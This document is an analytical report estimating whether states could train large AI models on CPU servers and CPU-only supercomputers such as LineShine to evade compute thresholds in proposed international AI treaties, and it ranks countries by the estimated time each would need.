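Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still the largest public estimate for a training run. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to rely largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. Newer models have almost certainly taken more, but their developers don't publish the amounts.

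Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A rough estimate based on hardware is somewhat lower. A SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026) describes Grok 5 as being in training in May 2026 at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August. Half of them running for three months at 40% utilisation would do 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

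The frontier test's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of Grok 4's total and perhaps a twentieth of the largest run of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the first model known to exceed it was Grok 3, in February 2025. A state that passed the test could therefore match the largest training runs of early 2025, but not current ones. A higher threshold would be of little use because no machine without accelerators comes near it.

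### How long a run would take

The calculation needs four numbers:

time = training FLOP / (peak capacity × share diverted × utilisation)

Inspectors might apply the same reasoning to a single site. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, a data centre shows that it has too few unverified chip-hours left to carry out a violation. This section is about the total for a whole country.

China's general-purpose servers had a peak speed of 140 EFLOPS in 2023. If the government diverted 1% of them and ran that share at 10% utilisation, the diverted servers would do 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 7.1 million seconds, or 82 days.

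LineShine needs different assumptions because it is one machine built to work as a whole. The table assumes that its owners use it only for training and that it runs at 30% of its Linpack speed, or 0.66 EFLOPS.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1% of servers (179 EFLOPS in total) | 65 days | 18 years |
| China, 1% of servers (140 EFLOPS in total) | 82 days | 23 years |
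| A state with 1% of the world's servers (5 EFLOPS), using 1% of them | 6.3 years | 630 years |
| LineShine, whole machine | 18 days | 4.8 years |

With these inputs, the United States and China easily pass the limit test but fall far short on the frontier test. For comparison, Colossus 2 as it stood in August would take less than three days to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

### What CPU-only machines have achieved

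Until recently, it was common to rule out training large models on CPUs. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) calls GPUs and similar chips "the only options to train LLMs", on the grounds that a CPU has very few cores and that they are built for sequential tasks. That description fits most office servers fairly well, but LineShine's LX2 processor has 304 cores, each with its own matrix circuits.

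Measured speeds are now available from two training projects. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained two models of the forces between atoms on nearly all of LineShine. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* describes another project, which trained a model to compress images of the Earth. The last two columns of the table apply these speeds to the two tests.

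| Training on LineShine | EFLOPS achieved | Share of peak in that format | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic forces, 2.5 billion parameters, FP32 | 0.86 | 18% | 13 days | 3.7 years |
| Atomic forces, 11.5 billion parameters, FP32 | 1.20 | 24% | 10 days | 2.6 years |
| The same, including start-up time | 1.03 | 21% | 11 days | 3.1 years |
| Earth images, 6.3 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1.54 | 16% | 8 days | 2.1 years |

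All four speeds are above the 0.66 EFLOPS assumed earlier, so 30% of Linpack speed was a cautious guess.

Zhou and colleagues also ran their program on a Chinese supercomputer they call CNIS, which has about 45,000 accelerators. The program reached 36% of CNIS's FP32 peak in the training loop and 26% with start-up included. It was somewhat less efficient on the CPU-only LineShine, where it reached 24% and 21%.

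These results carry over to language models only in part. Models of atomic forces need full 32-bit precision and a second round of derivatives, which doubles the computation needed for training. Language models need neither. But the atomic models are far smaller than a leading language model, and the runs were short. The larger model's 1,000 training steps came to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which takes about 48 minutes at the sustained speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take more than 300 times as long, and such a short test is little evidence of how often nodes would fail over weeks.

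Reaching that efficiency also took a lot of tuning, which made each training step of the larger model five times as fast. The untuned program therefore probably reached only about 5% of peak. The language-model tests on OceanLight, the older Chinese machine, also exceeded one exaflop/s, but they didn't include a full run either.

No comparable measurement exists for ordinary servers at anywhere near this scale, so the 10% in the formula is an assumption. If a purpose-built supercomputer starts at 5% and reaches 16% to 24% after expert tuning, 10% looks optimistic for a large number of office servers, and 2% would not be surprising.

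### Which results survive other inputs

The share diverted and the utilisation are both guesses, and they are multiplied together, so the times can move a long way.

| Share diverted and utilisation | Run | United States | China | State with 5 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 10^24 | 11 months | 14 months | 32 years |
| | 10^26 | 89 years | 113 years | 3,170 years |
| 1% and 10% | 10^24 | 65 days | 82 days | 6.3 years |
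| | 10^26 | 18 years | 23 years | 630 years |
| 5% and 20% | 10^24 | 6 days | 8 days | 8 months |
| | 10^26 | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 63 years |
| 10% and 30% | 10^24 | 2 days | 3 days | 11 weeks |
| | 10^26 | 7 months | 9 months | 21 years |

The United States passes the limit test with 1% of its servers if utilisation is above 1.8%, and China does if it is above 2.3%. Either could make up for lower utilisation by diverting more servers, so the finding that both pass is fairly robust, though not certain.

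The United States and China fail the frontier test, and that result is robust for a different reason. With a tenth of its servers, the United States would need about 18% utilisation to pass, and China about 23%. LineShine reached similar utilisation only after expert tuning and on a far better network. In this table, a state with 1% of the world's servers never passes the frontier test, and it passes the limit test only if it diverts several percent of its machines and runs them well.

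The 2023 server figures are also out of date. If China now has about 240 EFLOPS, as industry forecasts imply, its 82-day estimate falls to 48 days and its 23-year estimate to 13 years. The matrix circuits in newer servers would also help an evader, but neither they nor the added capacity would close a twentyfold gap alone.

The choice of limit matters at least as much as any of this. At 10^25 FLOP, American servers would need 1.8 years and Chinese servers 2.3 years on the original inputs, so both countries would fail. LineShine would still pass, in under six months. MIRI's limit on further training of an existing model is much lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and a state with only 5 EFLOPS would exceed it in less than eight months. A country with 1% of the world's servers therefore holds enough to matter for this rule.

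### The argument for evasion and its weak points

The claim that a state could evade a treaty through non-accelerator compute depends on four premises:

1. The state holds the capacity.
2. The treaty does not count it.
3. The government can spare enough of it, and the machines can work together for as long as the run lasts.
4. The resulting model would matter.

All four premises must be true of the same machines, but the machines that best fit one premise tend to fit another poorly.

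#### Holding the capacity

The counts are accurate enough for the largest holders. Published estimates of China's server capacity differ by a factor of 1.3, and an error of that size would not make China fail the limit test.

Slow memory can leave processors waiting for data, so that they train models more slowly than their peak speed implies, but this is a serious limit only in the newest servers, which have matrix circuits. A dual-processor server of the kind common in the 2023 stock can read roughly 0.4 terabytes per second from memory, while an H100 can read more than 3. But the server is also about 155 times slower at arithmetic, so its memory is faster relative to its processing speed. It can read a byte for about every 16 operations, while an H100 can read one for about every 300.

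Memory capacity isn't an obstacle either. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 11 terabytes, at a typical 16 bytes per parameter. By Dongarra's figures, LineShine has roughly 13,000 terabytes, including about 1,500 of high-bandwidth memory.

#### Escaping the count

This premise is weak for supercomputers. MIRI's draft explicitly covers them, and a treaty that overlooked them could easily be amended, since there are few machines and their locations are known. LineShine, for example, has topped a public ranking twice. This argument doesn't apply to secret supercomputers, and China has kept exascale machines off the list before. CNIS appears to be another unlisted machine, as TOP500 (2026) reports no big Chinese system other than LineShine. But CNIS is built from accelerators, so a treaty would count it if inspectors knew of it.

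The premise that a treaty would not cover the hardware is much stronger for ordinary servers. MIRI's draft is ambiguous about them, and the other main proposals would leave them out. It takes nearly 2,500 servers to match the draft's threshold of 16 H100s, and many banks, ministries and web companies have at least that number. Registering them all would extend the treaty to most of the digital economy, which negotiators would probably refuse to do.

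Baker and colleagues would oversee larger runs, which use thousands of AI chips for months. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would not violate such a treaty, and nobody would need office servers to carry it out, so the limit test matters only under a strict treaty like MIRI's.

#### Sparing the machines and using them together

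Electricity is no barrier to the limit test. One percent of China's general-purpose servers is about 219,000 machines, which would draw 110 megawatts at half a kilowatt each. That is a little under 1% of the average power use of Chinese data centres, and most of these servers are already switched on. Electricity is no barrier for LineShine either, which draws 42 megawatts according to TOP500 (2026) and would use about 18 gigawatt-hours in 18 days.

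Losing 1% of servers would hardly disrupt civilian services, because ordinary servers are nearly idle much of the time. A government could probably find that many servers in its own ministries and state companies.

The frontier test, however, would be hard for either China or the United States to meet unnoticed. At 10% utilisation, China would need 5 million servers, or 23% of its total, to finish 10^26 FLOP in a year. CAICT estimates that internet companies use 38.6% of the country's general-purpose capacity, so this would be equivalent to taking three-fifths of the capacity behind China's online shops, payments, maps and social media for a year. The United States would need 18% of its servers, most of which presumably belong to companies that could challenge a seizure in court.

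Slow links between machines are the most serious obstacle, and they also affect the limit test. Computers training one model have to keep exchanging results, and the total traffic grows with the number of computers. China's 219,000 servers would be almost ten times as numerous as LineShine's nodes. Each LineShine node has a 1,600 gigabit-per-second connection, while an ordinary server has perhaps 10 to 25 gigabits per second.

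Even LineShine's network limits how efficiently a problem can be spread across the machine, and an office network would do much worse. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same problem on the whole machine instead of an eighth of it, efficiency fell to about 51%. It stayed at 90% only when they enlarged the problem in proportion to the machine.

Even low utilisation would be enough to meet the limit test. China would need 2.3%, and if it achieved only 1%, the government could compensate by diverting 3% of servers. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres act as one, and conclude that a treaty may have to monitor fairly small sites. It is unknown whether this would extend to hundreds of thousands of ordinary servers, and nobody has published a test. A single good test would do more to settle the question than any improvement in the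 server counts.

#### Whether the model would matter

A training run of 10^24 FLOP uses a five-hundredth of the compute that went into Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A government that broke a treaty to train a model weaker than one it could download for free would take a large risk and gain nothing. LineShine's importance is also in doubt. Experts told Reuters (2026) that its first place may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's standing in AI.

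The main answer to this objection is that algorithms are improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's Grok 4 after about five and a half years. On the original inputs, China's servers could do 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. In just under three years, that much computation would be equivalent to 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms. A state with 5 EFLOPS would need nearly six years to reach the same level.

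Those dates are probably too early. Researchers found the past improvements by running many experiments on accelerators, which a strict treaty would restrict, and methods tuned for accelerators may work less well on CPUs. MIRI's draft would also ban much of the research. Still, the effect would disappear only if progress slowed a great deal. If methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, China's servers would reach that point in eight years, and a treaty is supposed to last longer than that.

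A large state may also have little reason to choose this route, because it could use undeclared AI accelerators instead. About 8,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, and that is between 0.5% and 3% of the chips that Epoch AI believes smugglers brought into China. A government with that many undeclared accelerators would have no use for office servers. CPUs that the treaty doesn't cover become the main concern only once inspectors are confident that they have found nearly all the accelerators.

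### Sorting the states

No state passes both tests. The table assumes that 1% of ordinary servers are diverted and run at 10% utilisation, and that large CPU-only supercomputers run at 30% of their Linpack speed. It assigns servers to France and Italy in proportion to their shares of the European Union's economic output, as was done for Germany.

| | Servers, time for 10^24 FLOP | CPU-only supercomputer, time for 10^24 FLOP | Limit test | Frontier test |
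|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 82 days | 18 days (LineShine) | passes | fails, but comes closest |
| United States | 65 days | – | passes | fails |
| European Union as a whole | 4–6 months | – | passes | fails |
| Japan | 15 months | 3 months (Fugaku) | passes | fails |
| Germany | 15–25 months | – | fails | fails |
| France, Italy | 2–5 years | – | fails | fails |
| United Kingdom | 2.5–4 years | – | fails | fails |
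| South Korea, India | 4.5–7 years | – | fails | fails |
| Russia | 4.5–11 years | – | fails | fails |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Iran, North Korea | 8 years or more | – | fails | fails |

The European Union meets the threshold mostly because its 27 members are counted together. This assumes that all their governments would break a treaty together and that none would reveal it. Germany has more servers than any other member but does not meet the threshold alone.

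Japan qualifies only because of its Fugaku supercomputer. If the treaty covered supercomputers, as MIRI's draft does, Japan would pass neither test. The United States, China and the European Union would still qualify, though China would have to rely on its ordinary servers.

China is closest to passing both. LineShine could finish 10^26 FLOP within a year if it sustained about 29% of its FP16 peak. The best published figure for a whole training run is 16%. Dongarra reports that well-tuned matrix routines can use more than 40% of the matrix circuits' capacity, but a full run always does worse than its best routine. Another year or two of software work, or a second machine of the same kind, might be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year.

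#### If older GPUs were uncovered as well

Several placements change if the treaty covers only the H100 and later chips, because older GPUs train large models well. The 2024 paper that dismissed CPUs gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model that took about 21 days to train on 2,048 A100s. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token (a word or part of one), the training took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies 47% utilisation of the chips.

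At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 8,000 H100-equivalents. The United States would need 2% to 5% of its A100-generation chips for this and China 7% to 16%, so both countries would pass the two tests. The American supercomputer Frontier could pass the frontier test alone by running at 30% of its mixed-precision speed for about 11 months. The European Union would need between a fifth and a half of its A100s, which makes it a borderline case.

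Smaller states would pass the limit test with a single machine. At 30% of their Linpack speeds, Italy's HPC6 would take 81 days to do 10^24 FLOP and Finland's LUMI would take 102. Russia would pass too, if its hardware survived the drone strikes of October 2026. At the speed per GPU reached in training LLaMA, the 3,776 A100s in Yandex's three supercomputers could do the same amount in three weeks, and a third of them could do it in two months. Leaving out older GPUs would therefore be a worse mistake than leaving out servers. It would also be much easier to avoid, since these chips sit in a modest number of data centres and already look like accelerators to an inspector.

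The sorting leaves out personal devices because governments control so few of them. If 1% of Russia's gaming cards ran at 10% utilisation, they would pass the limit test in one to ten months. But those cards are in hundreds of thousands of homes, on household internet connections, and there is no reason to think they would reach 10%.

#### What an error of a factor of two would change

Halving or doubling a country's server capacity doubles or halves its time, so the placements near one year are the fragile ones.

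- Germany would pass the limit test if it had twice the servers, except at the very bottom of its range.
- France would pass only if its capacity were twice the top of its range.
- The European Union would fail by about three weeks if it had half of the lowest estimate.
- Japan would pass on servers alone if it had twice as many. Fugaku already puts it through, and would still do so at half the assumed speed.
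- China's place on the frontier test would not change because of its servers. But at the best speed measured so far LineShine needs 2.1 years, so doubling that speed would bring China almost exactly to the line.

The United States and China pass the limit test even with half the servers, in 130 and 165 days respectively. The United Kingdom, South Korea, India and Russia fail it even with twice as many. Russia's server total could be wrong by as much as a factor of four, but Russia would still need 19 months with four times the middle of its range.

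The share of servers diverted matters more than any of these errors. If a government used 5% of its servers instead of 1%, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom would all pass the limit test, and South Korea, India and Russia would pass at the upper ends of their ranges. How many machines a government would be willing and able to take is a political question that we can't resolve with better hardware counts.
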